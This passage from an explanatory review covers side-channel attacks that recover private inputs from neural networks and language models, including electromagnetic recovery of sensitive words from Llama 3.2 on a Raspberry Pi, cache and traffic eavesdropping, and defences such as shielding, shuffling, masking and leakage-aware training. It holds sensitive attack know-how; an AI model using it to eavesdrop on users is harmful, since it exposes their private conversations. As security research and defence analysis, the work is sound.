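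Liu and colleagues then looked for differences between individual tokens. They compared traces in which the model's first output token was "H", the start of "Happiness", with traces in which it was "Sad", the start of "Sadness". They examined the next step, in which the model takes this token as input and produces the second. The leakage test statistic exceeded the usual threshold of 4.5, although traces this long can exceed it by chance. They tested only one pair of tokens and did not train an attack model, so the pilot found a possible leak but did not measure how often an attacker could identify the right word.

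### Fifty sensitive words

In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues studied what the electromagnetic field reveals when Llama 3.2 1B runs on a Raspberry Pi 5. They used 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". For every trace, they gave the model the same instruction, changing only the word W: "Say the words 'hello W' and nothing else, with no punctuation." The model replied with two tokens, "hello" and the word, so the sensitive word was always the second token.

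They recorded the multiplication of the hidden state, h, by W, the last large calculation in each step. This model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers and its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the calculation multiplies about 263 million pairs of numbers. Only h changes from one step to the next, while the weights in W stay the same. The model multiplies each number in h by 128,256 different weights, which gives that number many chances to affect the field.

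The researchers collected 120,750 traces, or 2,415 per word. They used 70% of them for training, 15% for choosing the best version of the attack model and 15% for the final test. They converted each trace of about 11 million readings into a spectrogram of 256 × 256 pixels. They then used the spectrograms to further train ResNet-18, an image network already trained to classify photographs. The resulting model identified the right word for 97.2% of the test traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. The right word was among its top five predictions for 99.95% of the test traces.

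Pretraining on photographs greatly improved accuracy. In a pilot with 30 of the words, a pretrained ResNet-18 was 98.3% accurate, while the best network without pretraining reached only 23.9%. Transformer-based image networks stayed near 7% even with pretraining. Transformers had also failed to beat a convolutional network in the ScaAR experiments.

An attacker needs far fewer traces than the researchers collected. The table shows accuracy for different amounts of training data. The last row is for a second attack, described below, which ranks every token in the vocabulary.

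| Traces per word | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right word out of 50 | 66.1% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Right token out of 128,256 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

With 250 traces per word, the attacker needs 12,500 traces in total. Liu and colleagues recorded a similar number, 10,000 to 13,000, for each image classifier and set of pictures.

### One calculation per word

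The 97.2% result comes from an unusually easy task. Each word always followed the same instruction, and Alhalawani and colleagues note that the same word in the same prompt always gives exactly the same hidden state. The 2,415 traces for "cancer" are therefore repeated recordings of a single calculation, as in a template attack on a cipher, whereas the pictures in a class such as "dog" differ from one another. The attack model had to distinguish only 50 calculations.

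In a real conversation, "cancer" could follow almost any text, and its hidden state would vary. To see by how much, the researchers ran the 50 words through 17 differently worded prompts and compared the hidden states using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers a and b is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.82 for the same word in different prompts, 0.71 for different words in the same prompt, and 0.60 when both differed. The word mattered more than the prompt, as the researchers point out, but the prompt mattered too. They made this comparison in software and did not report how accurately an attack model trained on one prompt would recognise words in traces from another. That accuracy would be a much better guide to real conversations than the 97.2% figure.

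The test also ran on the same board that supplied the training traces, with a fixed clock speed and a hardware signal to find the right part of each trace.

### A pattern in the failed models

Alhalawani and colleagues tried eight attack models that worked directly on the raw traces, the largest with 1.16 billion parameters. These models identified the right word only 5.3% to 6.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that the trace contains the information but that such networks can't extract it from so many readings. However, ScaAR's network succeeded on long raw traces, so length alone may not explain the failure.

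Five of the eight models guessed the right word about 6.0% of the time and had it in their top five about 30% of the time. These scores would be expected from a model that can sort traces perfectly into three groups of words but can't tell the words within a group apart. A group of n words supplies n/50 of the traces, and the model guesses right for 1/n of them, so each group adds 1/50 to the accuracy. Three groups give 3/50, or 6%, with one guess and 30% with five.

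Three recording sessions, each covering about a third of the words, would produce this pattern, because equipment drifts between sessions. Some shared property of the words could also produce it. Alhalawani and colleagues don't give the recording order, so an attack model may partly recognise the time of recording, as with ScaAR's Raspberry Pi result.

Drift is unlikely to explain most of the 97.2%, though. The researchers covered one rectangle of the spectrogram at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Covering a single low-frequency rectangle in the middle third of the recording could bring accuracy close to zero, while covering the beginning or the end made little difference. According to their analysis of the program, the chip multiplies h by the weights in the middle of the recording, after loading the weights and before converting the results to another number format. A change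 in temperature or probe position should affect the whole recording. The drop in accuracy may be exaggerated, since a network can also fail because it was not trained on partly covered spectrograms. Testing on traces from a new session would settle whether drift explains most of the accuracy.

### Words the attacker did not prepare for

Like ScaAR's attack model, the 50-word attack model always picks one of the classes it learned in training. Alhalawani and colleagues tested it on traces of words it had not been trained on: medical terms, words that language models use often, and random English words. Its confidence was lower for the frequent and random words, but often as high for the new medical terms as for the words it was trained on.

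The attack model's high-confidence guesses can be wrong, which is a problem for an attacker who wants the exact word. But a wrong guess could still reveal the topic. If the model predicts "cancer" with high confidence when the reply contains "tumour", the attacker still learns that the conversation is about health. The model probably confuses related words because they have similar hidden states, so the chip handles similar numbers when it produces them.

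The researchers showed this by plotting the confidence for each group, but did not set a threshold or count false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate would matter, as with rare attributes in photographs. At 2%, a 300-token reply would produce about six false alarms even if the conversation had nothing to do with health.

### Recovering the hidden state

To recover words outside the list, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second attack model to predict the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state instead of a word. The weights of Llama 3.2 1B are public, so the attacker can multiply the predicted state by W, just as the model does, to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The true token scored highest for 94.3% of the test traces.

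For these traces, this was nearly the same task as choosing among 50 words, because every trace came from one of the 50 profiled words and each word had only one hidden state. An attack model that learned to output the right one of those 50 states would score well against the entire vocabulary, even if it never output a state for any of the other 128,206 tokens. The zeros in the earlier table show that learning to output the states took more data than learning the labels.

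An attack model is best tested on words that were not in its training data, and the first version did poorly on them. For 25 such words, the true token was in the top 100 for only 11.8% of traces, and its median rank was 1,327. Two successive changes improved these results.

The first was centring. Hidden states for different words are alike, with an average similarity of 0.60. Always predicting the average state, without using the trace, would already give a similarity of about 0.77 to the true state, so training does little to make the attack model learn the small differences between words. The researchers therefore subtracted the average state μ from every training example, trained the attack model to predict only the remainder, and added μ back before multiplying by W.

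The hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a similarity of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In the real data, this centring reduced the average similarity between different words from 0.60 to about −0.01, while the same word in different prompts kept a similarity of 0.55. The median rank of unseen words improved to 443. The top guesses also became more sensible, and those for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient" instead of common words such as "the".

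The second step was to change the training objective. Previously, the attack model was trained to make its predicted state point in the same direction as the true one. The new version multiplied the predicted state by W during training and minimized −ln p, where p is the probability that softmax gives the true token among all 128,256. This matches how the attacker uses the prediction. The final version also had a penalty that lowered the score of the highest-scoring wrong token.

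| What the training rewarded | In the top 5 | In the top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar state, without centring | – | 11.8% | 1,327 |
| Similar state, with centring | 2.6% | 28.7% | 443 |
| The same, plus a penalty for the closest wrong word | 7.3% | 28.2% | 365 |
| High probability among all tokens | 0.0% | 63.8% | 55 |
| The same, plus a penalty for the top wrong token | 0.0% | 67.0% | 54 |

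A median rank of 54 out of 128,256 is a large improvement, but the final version never ranked the right word in its top five. The version in the third row is better for an attacker who acts only on the top few guesses.

The training may explain the zeros. It rewarded the attack model only for ranking a profiled word first, so the profiled words may fill the top places whatever the trace contains. If all 50 did, an unseen word could rank no higher than 51st, which is close to the median ranks of 54 and 55. An attacker could then remove the profiled words and find the right word near the top of the remaining list. This is only a guess, because Alhalawani and colleagues don't list which words ranked highest, but they could check it with the data they have.

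The attack model may have ranked some unseen words highly only because it had learned to favour medical vocabulary. Most of the training words were medical, as were some of the unseen ones, so a model with this bias could rank an unseen medical term highly without using the trace. It could therefore beat a random ranking, which would put the right token in the top 100 only 0.08% of the time. A fairer test is whether the right word usually ranks above the other 24 unseen words for the same trace. If it does, the trace must be contributing to the ranking.

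The percentages are also less precise than one would expect from thousands of traces, because the traces cover only 25 unseen words. If each word had the same number of traces, it accounted for 4% of the total, so the difference between 63.8% and 67.0% is smaller than one word's share.

### Can the attacker read the prompt?

The hidden state depends on the whole text so far, so it also contains information about the prompt. Researchers with access to a model's exact internal numbers can often reconstruct the prompt from them. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered ten-token prompts exactly in 66.9% to 97.5% of cases from the final hidden states of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. The rate rose as they considered more candidates for each token.

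Other researchers have started from next-token probabilities. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 exactly from the probabilities at a single step. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved that these probabilities contain the same information as the hidden state, apart from a fixed linear transformation. By using 64 steps instead of one, they also raised exact recovery from 24% to 51% for the chat version of Llama 2. An eavesdropper who recorded a whole reply would likewise have a hidden state to estimate for every token.

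Alhalawani and colleagues applied this idea to hidden states predicted from the electromagnetic field. They ran about 2.7 million prompts through Llama 3.2 1B in software, which took no extra measurements, and recorded the exact hidden states. They used most of the prompt-state pairs to train a second language model, T5, to reconstruct each prompt from its state. They then gave T5 the states predicted from the traces of 1,024 prompts. The recovered prompts contained the right keyword in 88.7% of cases, and their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) had an average similarity of 0.82 to those of the originals.

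One recovered prompt, "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words," was close in meaning to the original. The researchers had kept all 17 of their own prompt wordings out of T5's training data, but that data included 136,000 prompts made by filling words into other generic phrasings.

The submitted prompts were also nearly identical. Each told the model to say "hello" and a keyword, so only the keyword varied, and it was also the reply. An attacker could do better without T5 by inserting the predicted keyword into the instruction, which is already known from profiling. The 50-word attack model identifies the keyword correctly 97.2% of the time, so this method would reproduce about 97% of prompts exactly, and the average similarity would be close to 1. With T5, the keyword was right 88.7% of the time.

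That guess uses a sentence that T5 never saw, but an attacker who didn't know the exact wording could write "Repeat the phrase 'hello coping'", changing only the keyword each time. This should score about as well as T5's versions, which are nearly the same. Alhalawani and colleagues report no score for any fixed sentence.

The instruction in the recovered prompts may not come from the victim's trace. The attack model that predicts hidden states was trained on a single instruction, so all its training examples share whatever that instruction contributes to h. The attack model can reproduce this shared part regardless of the trace, and T5 can then turn it into a request to repeat something. The keyword must come from the trace, but recovering it from the step that produces it is the same task as the word-recognition attack.

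The similarity of 0.82 is also hard to interpret because texts that look unrelated can score highly. Morris and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to guess prompts from the most likely next tokens. The guesses were never exactly right and shared little wording with the originals, but their average similarity was between 0.75 and 0.79. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting the measure because the scores were always so high. Scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, and Alhalawani and colleagues don't say which model they used.

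A convincing test would use prompts that ask for different things and don't contain the words of the reply. The researchers could then compare T5's version with a guess based only on the recognised reply. Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence that a trace can reveal a repeated keyword, but not that it can reveal a prompt.

### A stricter test, using power

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test, although they measured power. They studied models that compress the earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state, and reuse it for later replies. They wrote conversations for invented people, each with a private fact that had four possible values. Then they programmed an FPGA to perform one operation from such a model, the multiplication that reads the recurrent state.

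The attack model was trained on some of these people and tested on 64 others, whose conversations also used different wording. It identified the correct value for 49 of the 64, compared with 16 expected by guessing. When the researchers replaced the private state with public data and kept everything else the same, an attack model trained on the resulting traces got 18 right. This control makes drift or recording order a much less likely explanation.

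Conditions were otherwise easier than on the Raspberry Pi, because the FPGA ran at only 10 MHz, ran nothing else and repeated each part of the calculation 64 times, and the researchers averaged many runs. Fu and colleagues also estimated people's ages from the power readings of a data-centre graphics processor. Their average error for 60 people was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age of the training group. Each estimate took more than five minutes of repeated requests.

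### Easier ways to eavesdrop

An attacker who can run a program on the victim's computer doesn't need a probe. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and programs on the same machine share parts of it. The attacker can infer which data another program has just used by timing their own program's memory accesses.

Gao and colleagues used a spy program to watch the table in which a language model looks up each token it reads. The table leaks both the prompt and the reply because every generated token is fed back into the model. On average, recovered replies differed from the originals by 5.2% of their characters, and recovered prompts by 17.3%. Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes their tokens together in the prefill phase, which scrambles the order. The attack requires that the spy program share access to the model's data and that the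 processor, rather than a graphics card, do the lookup.

Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, removed those two requirements by targeting the step that turns token numbers back into text. The signal was so weak that an attack model looking at one token at a time was right less than 1% of the time. The researchers instead sorted the signals into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn sequences of groups into plausible sentences. In controlled tests on general conversations, between 57% and 87% of the full replies matched the originals in meaning, as scored by another language model. On a live AI agent, 30% of reply openings matched. The scoring was sometimes lenient, and counted a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as a match for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

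The same method could strengthen an electromagnetic attack. A list that ranks the right word 54th is of little use by itself, but given such a list for every word in a sentence, a language model could look for the combination that makes sense. Alhalawani and colleagues recovered one word from each reply and didn't try this.

If the model runs on a remote server, the attacker can watch the encrypted network traffic instead. Many services send a reply in pieces as the model generates it, and encryption hides the content of these pieces but not their size or timing. McDonald and Bar Or collected the traffic of 28 models answering questions about the legality of money laundering and 11,716 questions on other subjects. They projected that for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000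 was about that topic.

There were too few other questions to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get two or three false alarms for every real conversation on the topic, and would miss most of the real conversations.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising and writing code, with an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 17% for guessing (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). Their 60,000 recordings came from only 60 different prompts, so if the same prompts appeared in training and testing, an attack model could do well by recognising them individually. *NetEcho* (2025) describes a more ambitious attack that tries to recover whole conversations from the traffic.

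These attacks have worked on longer and more varied text than the electromagnetic one, and they need no equipment next to the victim's device. But a model that runs offline sends no traffic, and an attacker may be unable to install a program on a locked device. An electromagnetic probe would be worth using in those cases.

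## What reduces the leak, and at what cost?

Engineers can weaken the signal that reaches the probe, add noise to it, rearrange the calculation, or make its switching depend less on the input. Researchers have mostly tested such defences against the theft of weights or cipher keys. The main exceptions are a fix for the max-pooling leak and a training method from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which were both tested against attacks on inputs. Liu and colleagues tested no defences against ScaAR.

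A defence that stops weight theft may not stop attribute recovery. A weight thief combines many traces that share the same weights, so a defence works if it makes the traces vary so much that the thief would need an impractical number of them. An attacker who wants an attribute has only one trace of the target input, but many calculations in that trace depend on the attribute. The attacker can also train a model on traces from the protected device, and the model can learn to ignore some kinds of variation.

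### Shields and enclosures

A changing magnetic field induces currents in a nearby sheet of metal, and these produce a field that opposes the original. The field inside the metal falls by a factor of 2.7 over each skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (πfμ))

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, μ its magnetic permeability and f the frequency of the field. In copper, δ is about 6.5 micrometres at 100 MHz and 65 micrometres at 1 MHz. A copper sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick is therefore about 15 skin depths thick at 100 MHz but only 1.5 at 1 MHz. The sheet would work less well against slow signals, such as those of a power-supply circuit. In practice, much of the field escapes through gaps for cables, buttons and ventilation. The shield must also cover the back of the board, where Liu and colleagues found their best capacitor. A phone can't have a fully sealed metal case, because its radio signals have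 to get out.

None of the studies described here measured how a shield affects an attack on inputs. A modest shield might do little, because it weakens the chip's noise along with the signal. Suppose an attacker can tell two classes apart 98% of the time, and the chip's noise is ten times as strong as the measuring equipment's. A shield that makes the field ten times weaker would lower the attacker's accuracy only to 92%, while one that makes the field a hundred times weaker would lower accuracy to 58%, because the equipment's noise would then drown out the signal.

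Shielding should also work against attribute recovery, because it reduces the information in every trace, whatever the attacker is looking for. It gives no protection against someone who can open the case.

### Noise and clock jitter

A chip can also include circuits that switch at random to add noise. This should hinder an attacker who has only one trace of an input more than one who is stealing the network's weights. In the earlier example of a second program running on the chip, adding noise three times as strong as the existing noise reduced the attacker's accuracy from 98% to 74%. An attacker stealing weights could make up for the same noise by collecting ten times as many traces, but an attacker trying to recover an input can't make the victim photograph the same scene ten times.

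The circuits that generate random noise use power whenever they run. They also have to be close to the circuits they protect and produce noise at the same frequencies. Otherwise, the attacker can move the probe away from the noise or filter it out.

Clock jitter randomly varies the clock's timing, so the same operation appears at different points in different traces. This disrupts correlation analysis, which compares traces at fixed points. ScaAR's convolutional attack model is less sensitive to timing and kept most of its accuracy when Liu and colleagues shifted whole traces by up to 10% of their length. They did not test the stretching and compression of parts of a trace that jitter also causes, so jitter could reduce accuracy more than those shifts did. However, an attacker can profile a device with the same jitter and train the attack model to tolerate it.

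### Shuffling the operations

A processor can get a similar effect by inserting dummy instructions at random. *ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) tested this on Ibex, an open-source processor design with optional dummy instructions. The option failed because the total running time revealed how much extra work the processor had done. The researchers kept only traces of similar length, which were well aligned, and recovered the weights from them.

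ShuffleV changes the order of the real instructions instead. It loads the next few into a small buffer and randomly picks one that doesn't depend on an unfinished result. Its designers ran it on an FPGA at 50 MHz and attacked a calculation with five weights, using up to a million electromagnetic traces.

| Processor | Extra running time | Traces needed to recover a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex | – | 150 to 670 |
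| Ibex with dummy instructions | 37.5% | 10,000 to 37,000 |
| ShuffleV, four-instruction buffer | 13.7% | 45,000 to 130,000 for four weights, each narrowed to five candidates; fifth not recovered |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | 41.8% | None recovered with a million |

On six full-size image networks, shuffling alone added 9% to 13% to the running time. For a small network, it raised the energy per inference by 14%, or 22% with dummy instructions. The whole test system needed about 23% more logic circuits.

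Narkthong and colleagues tested shuffling only against attacks that steal weights and cipher keys, and there is good reason to doubt that it would hide an input's class as well. Suppose that 100 operations in a layer each shift the reading by 0.4 mV when the picture shows a dog, and that each reading has independent noise of 1 mV. Without shuffling, an attacker who combines the readings is right 98% of the time. With shuffling, the attacker no longer knows which reading belongs to which operation but can still add them all up. If all the shifts go the same way, they total 40 mV against noise of 10 mV, and the attacker is still right 98% of the time. If half go up and half go down, they cancel, and the attacker learns nothing from the total.

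Real classes probably fall somewhere in between. A picture with a large black background causes less switching in the first layer, whatever order the chip processes its pixels in, so shuffling should hide where things are in a picture better than how much of it is dark.

ShuffleV also shifts operations only slightly in time, by up to about 20 clock cycles (0.4 microseconds) for multiplications in the neural-network test. ResNet50, one of the networks tested, takes 23 billion cycles on this kind of processor, so each layer stays almost exactly where it was in the trace. The shifts would barely affect an attack model that works on long stretches of a trace. Shuffling operations across a whole layer would protect the input better, but it would leave the layer's total activity unchanged.

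### Changing the weights at random

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) randomise the network by training several versions of each layer's weights and picking one version per layer at random for every inference. Two versions of each of three layers give 2³ = 8 possible networks. The defence runs without hardware changes on Google's Edge TPU, the commercial chip that Pankner and colleagues attacked to reconstruct images.

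During training, each small batch of examples passes through a random combination of versions, so that every combination works well. A term in the training objective also encourages the versions to differ. The Edge TPU can't use a random number to choose which version to run, so for a convolution it runs them all, multiplies the chosen version's output by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the results.

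The researchers compared traces of a fixed input with traces of random inputs. In a small digit classifier with two layers and two versions of each layer, the highest t-statistic fell from 312 to 101 in the last layer but only from 155 to 152 in the first. In a CIFAR-10 network, it fell by 48% to 60% in the later convolutions but only 10% in the first.

With eight versions and a much stronger reward for difference, t fell below the usual threshold of 4.5 for most of the digit classifier's last layer, but still reached 42 in the first layer. That test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, 42 corresponds to about 94 with 100,000 traces.

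| Network | Versions per protected layer | Inference time | Model size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 network | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 points |

Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that the defence "protects weights, not inputs". The first layer still processes the user's picture directly, and Liu and colleagues found signs of the class leak in that layer.

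Even the improvement in later layers may not help against a learned attack. Suppose that one reading averages 10 mV for dogs and 11 mV for trucks with version A of a layer, and 20 mV and 21 mV with version B, with noise of 0.25 mV. With 500 traces per class, t is about 63 if the layer always uses version A, but only about 3.2 if it chooses between A and B at random, because each class's readings are then spread over two distant values. An attacker can still tell 10 from 11 and 20 from 21, and so identifies the class correctly about 98% of the time.

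An attack model would learn this pattern from profiling a device with the same versions. A manufacturer could give every device its own set of versions, but would have to train each set separately. Even that might not be enough, since Power2Picture still rebuilt recognisable digits after the victim network was retrained.

### Masking

Masking randomises the data instead of the order or the weights. The chip splits each sensitive value into random shares and never handles the value itself. To hide a pixel of 200, it draws a random number from 0 to 255, say 77, and stores 77 and 200 − 77 = 123. If the chip's arithmetic wraps around between 255 and 0, either share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the pixel is.

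To multiply the pixel by a weight of 3, the chip multiplies each share separately:

3 × 77 = 231

3 × 123 = 369, which wraps around to 113

The results add up to 344, which wraps around to 88. Multiplying the pixel directly gives 600, which also wraps around to 88. A real circuit would use larger numbers so that the true result fits. Additions work the same way, so a masked chip can compute most of a layer one share at a time. ReLU is harder because neither share reveals whether the total is negative, so the chip needs special circuits to find the sign without combining the shares.

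Hardware masking requires substantial extra resources. Narkthong and colleagues cite a masked neural network on an FPGA that ran only 3.5% slower than the unmasked version but increased the area 5.9-fold. The chip also needs a constant supply of new random numbers.

Masking should carry over better than shuffling if it covers the input and everything calculated from it. It isn't perfect, because an attacker can combine the shares. Suppose the chip stores a bit b as two shares, a random bit r and a second bit that equals r if b is 0 and differs from r if b is 1. The shares then contain either no 1s or two when b is 0, and exactly one when b is 1. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, so a t-test on the average reading shows no difference, but the readings vary more when b is 0, which reveals b.

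How well this works depends on the noise. The table gives the best possible accuracy for guessing b from one reading that covers both shares, assuming the signal is proportional to the number of 1s.

| Noise, compared with the signal from one bit | Without masking | With two shares |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as strong | 98% | 97% |
| Equally strong | 69% | 60% |
| Twice as strong | 60% | 53% |

Masking barely reduces the leak when noise is low, so it works best combined with added noise. Using more shares also reduces the leak, but adds overhead.

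Attacks on masked ciphers give some idea of how well masking would protect a neural network. *Investigating Efficient Deep Learning Architectures For Side-Channel Attacks on AES* (2023) explains that neural networks can extract information even from highly protected ciphers, but usually can't recover a key byte reliably from a single trace. That is encouraging for a defender, because an eavesdropper gets only one trace per input, but a picture's class affects far more operations than a key byte does, so one trace may contain many readings to combine. With noise twice as strong as the signal, an attacker who combined 100 independent readings of the same bit would be right about 99% of the time without masking and still about 80% with it. None of the studies described here tested ScaAR on a masked network.

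### Constant time, constant activity

Constant-time code takes the same number of steps for every input. Shukla and colleagues removed most of the max-pooling leak by adding two lines of code, which did not affect the network's accuracy. However, they measured only timing, so their tests don't show how much an electromagnetic probe would still pick up.

Maji and colleagues wrote constant-time versions of other operations for microcontrollers. For an 8-bit number x, they calculate ReLU as follows:

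ReLU(x) = NOT(x >> 7) AND x

The shift, written >> 7, fills all eight places with the sign bit, which is 1 for negative numbers and 0 for the rest. NOT then reverses every bit. For −123, this gives 00000000, and combining that with the original number using AND gives zero. For 123, it gives 11111111, so AND leaves the number unchanged. The chip takes the same steps in both cases.

But this method handles eight 0s for a negative number and eight 1s for a positive one, which is the largest possible difference in Hamming weight. When Maji and colleagues compared power traces of positive and negative inputs, the t-statistic passed 4.5 after about 25 measurements. Correlation analysis could also still recover the weights from their constant-time multiplication. The code fixed the timing leak but left a strong power leak, which an electromagnetic probe would probably detect too.

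Removing the timing leak sometimes made the computation faster. The countermeasure replaced floating-point weights with numbers that share a common exponent, which simplifies addition. On the ATmega328P, 25 multiplications and additions took 25% longer, but on the other two chips they took about a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the original time. The new weights also needed 25% less storage. Removing a timing leak is therefore worthwhile, even though it can't solve the whole problem.

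Dual-rail precharge logic goes further by keeping the amount of switching constant. It represents each bit with a pair of wires and resets both before every step. The circuit then raises one wire for a 0 or the other for a 1, so exactly one wire in each pair switches whatever the data is. This should protect inputs as well as weights, because a dark picture and a bright one would cause the same amount of switching. The method needs at least twice as many wires, and Kurian and colleagues point out that it requires a custom chip or FPGA design. The pairs are also imperfectly balanced in practice. If one wire is slightly longer or closer to the probe, the field will still depend on which one switches.

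### Training the network to leak less

Engineers can also reduce the leak by choosing different weights for the same circuit. The work on networks built to leak showed that training can make power consumption depend more strongly on the class. Meyers describes a method from KIT that weakens this dependence.

Training requires knowing how a small change in a weight would change the trace, but no formula gives this for a real chip. The KIT researchers therefore trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict the trace from a picture and a set of weights. They then trained the victim network to classify digits correctly while keeping the surrogate's predicted traces as similar as possible across all pictures.

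They tested the result with the Power2Picture attack and its voltage sensors, again on handwritten digits.

| Version of the victim network | Rebuilt digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Original circuit, ordinary training | 65.75% |
| Weights streamed from memory, ordinary training | 38.70% |
| Weights streamed from memory, training against leakage | 22.07% |

In a summary of the work, Meyers reports that the attack's success fell by about 66%. This is the drop from the first row to the last, but more than half of it came from changing how the circuit loads its weights. The researchers made that change to try different weights without rebuilding the circuit, and the extra traffic seems to have hidden part of the signal. The new training reduced the attack's success by 43% compared with ordinary training on the same circuit.

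This is still a good result, because the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy and the training added no hardware or running time. The defence is also more relevant to attribute recovery than most, because it targets the trace's dependence on the input, and recognising a rebuilt digit amounts to identifying its class.

However, 22% is still about twice the success rate of guessing, and an attack model trained to name the digit directly might do better, since it wouldn't have to rebuild the picture first. The defence reduces only the leakage that the surrogate can predict, and a probe outside the chip may pick up signals that the voltage sensors miss. A better defence against ScaAR would train the surrogate on electromagnetic traces and penalise the network whenever an attack model could identify the class. The resulting network would then need to be tested with a newly trained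 attack model.

### Why encryption and local processing don't remove the leak

Encrypting stored pictures protects them from someone who copies the memory, but a chip that runs an ordinary network has to decrypt a picture before it can multiply its pixels, so its electromagnetic field still depends on the decrypted numbers. Encrypting the accelerator's design doesn't help either. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* reports that Gongye and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to work out the data flow and scheduling of a commercial accelerator whose design was encrypted.

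In principle, homomorphic encryption would remove this leak from the chip that runs the network, because the chip would compute only on encrypted data. Shukla and colleagues describe such methods as computationally intensive, which makes them a poor fit for a small camera or sensor. The user's device would still have to encrypt the input and decrypt the answer, and it could leak while doing so.

Software isolation stops one program from reading another's memory. It can help against spy programs, such as those that recover a chatbot's words from a shared cache, but not against an antenna, which measures the electromagnetic field without going through the operating system.

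Running a neural network on the user's device stops eavesdropping on network traffic, but it also puts the chip where a stranger could get near it. Local processing is still often better for privacy, especially at home, because an attacker has to get close to each victim instead of watching many users at once.

### When engineers want the leak

The same signals can also help protect a network. EMShepherd, for example, uses them to detect altered pictures. Meyers used voltage sensors on an FPGA to detect unfamiliar inputs, which a classifier would otherwise assign to one of its usual classes. The detector learns normal voltage patterns and flags any trace that crosses a threshold.

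For a digit classifier, Meyers set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of ordinary digits. The detector then wrongly accepted 31% of clothing pictures and 13% of CIFAR-10 photographs, while the best of five software methods accepted 54% of each. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly accepted 78% of traffic signs, compared with 48% for the best software method, although it rejected almost all random noise.

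The detection circuit took up only 0.03% of the FPGA's look-up tables and could produce its result before the inference finished. The sensors needed more power, and together with the detector they used nearly a quarter of the system's total power.

Meyers also describes a detector for hardware faults, which can result from ageing or radiation. The researchers flipped some of a network's stored weights and looked for changes in the voltage. By combining evidence from several inferences, they detected more than 99% of the faults without false alarms in most tests. With 5% of the weights flipped, detection took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds at 30 pictures per second. In a traffic-sign network, they couldn't detect flips in 1% of the weights in a reasonable time, but those flips reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

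These detectors conflict with some of the defences. Training a network to produce the same trace for every picture would also make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect, and masking would hide many of the differences the sensors measure. A metal shield avoids the conflict because it blocks a probe outside the device without affecting sensors inside the chip. But it would not stop attacks like Power2Picture, which use the same kind of sensor.
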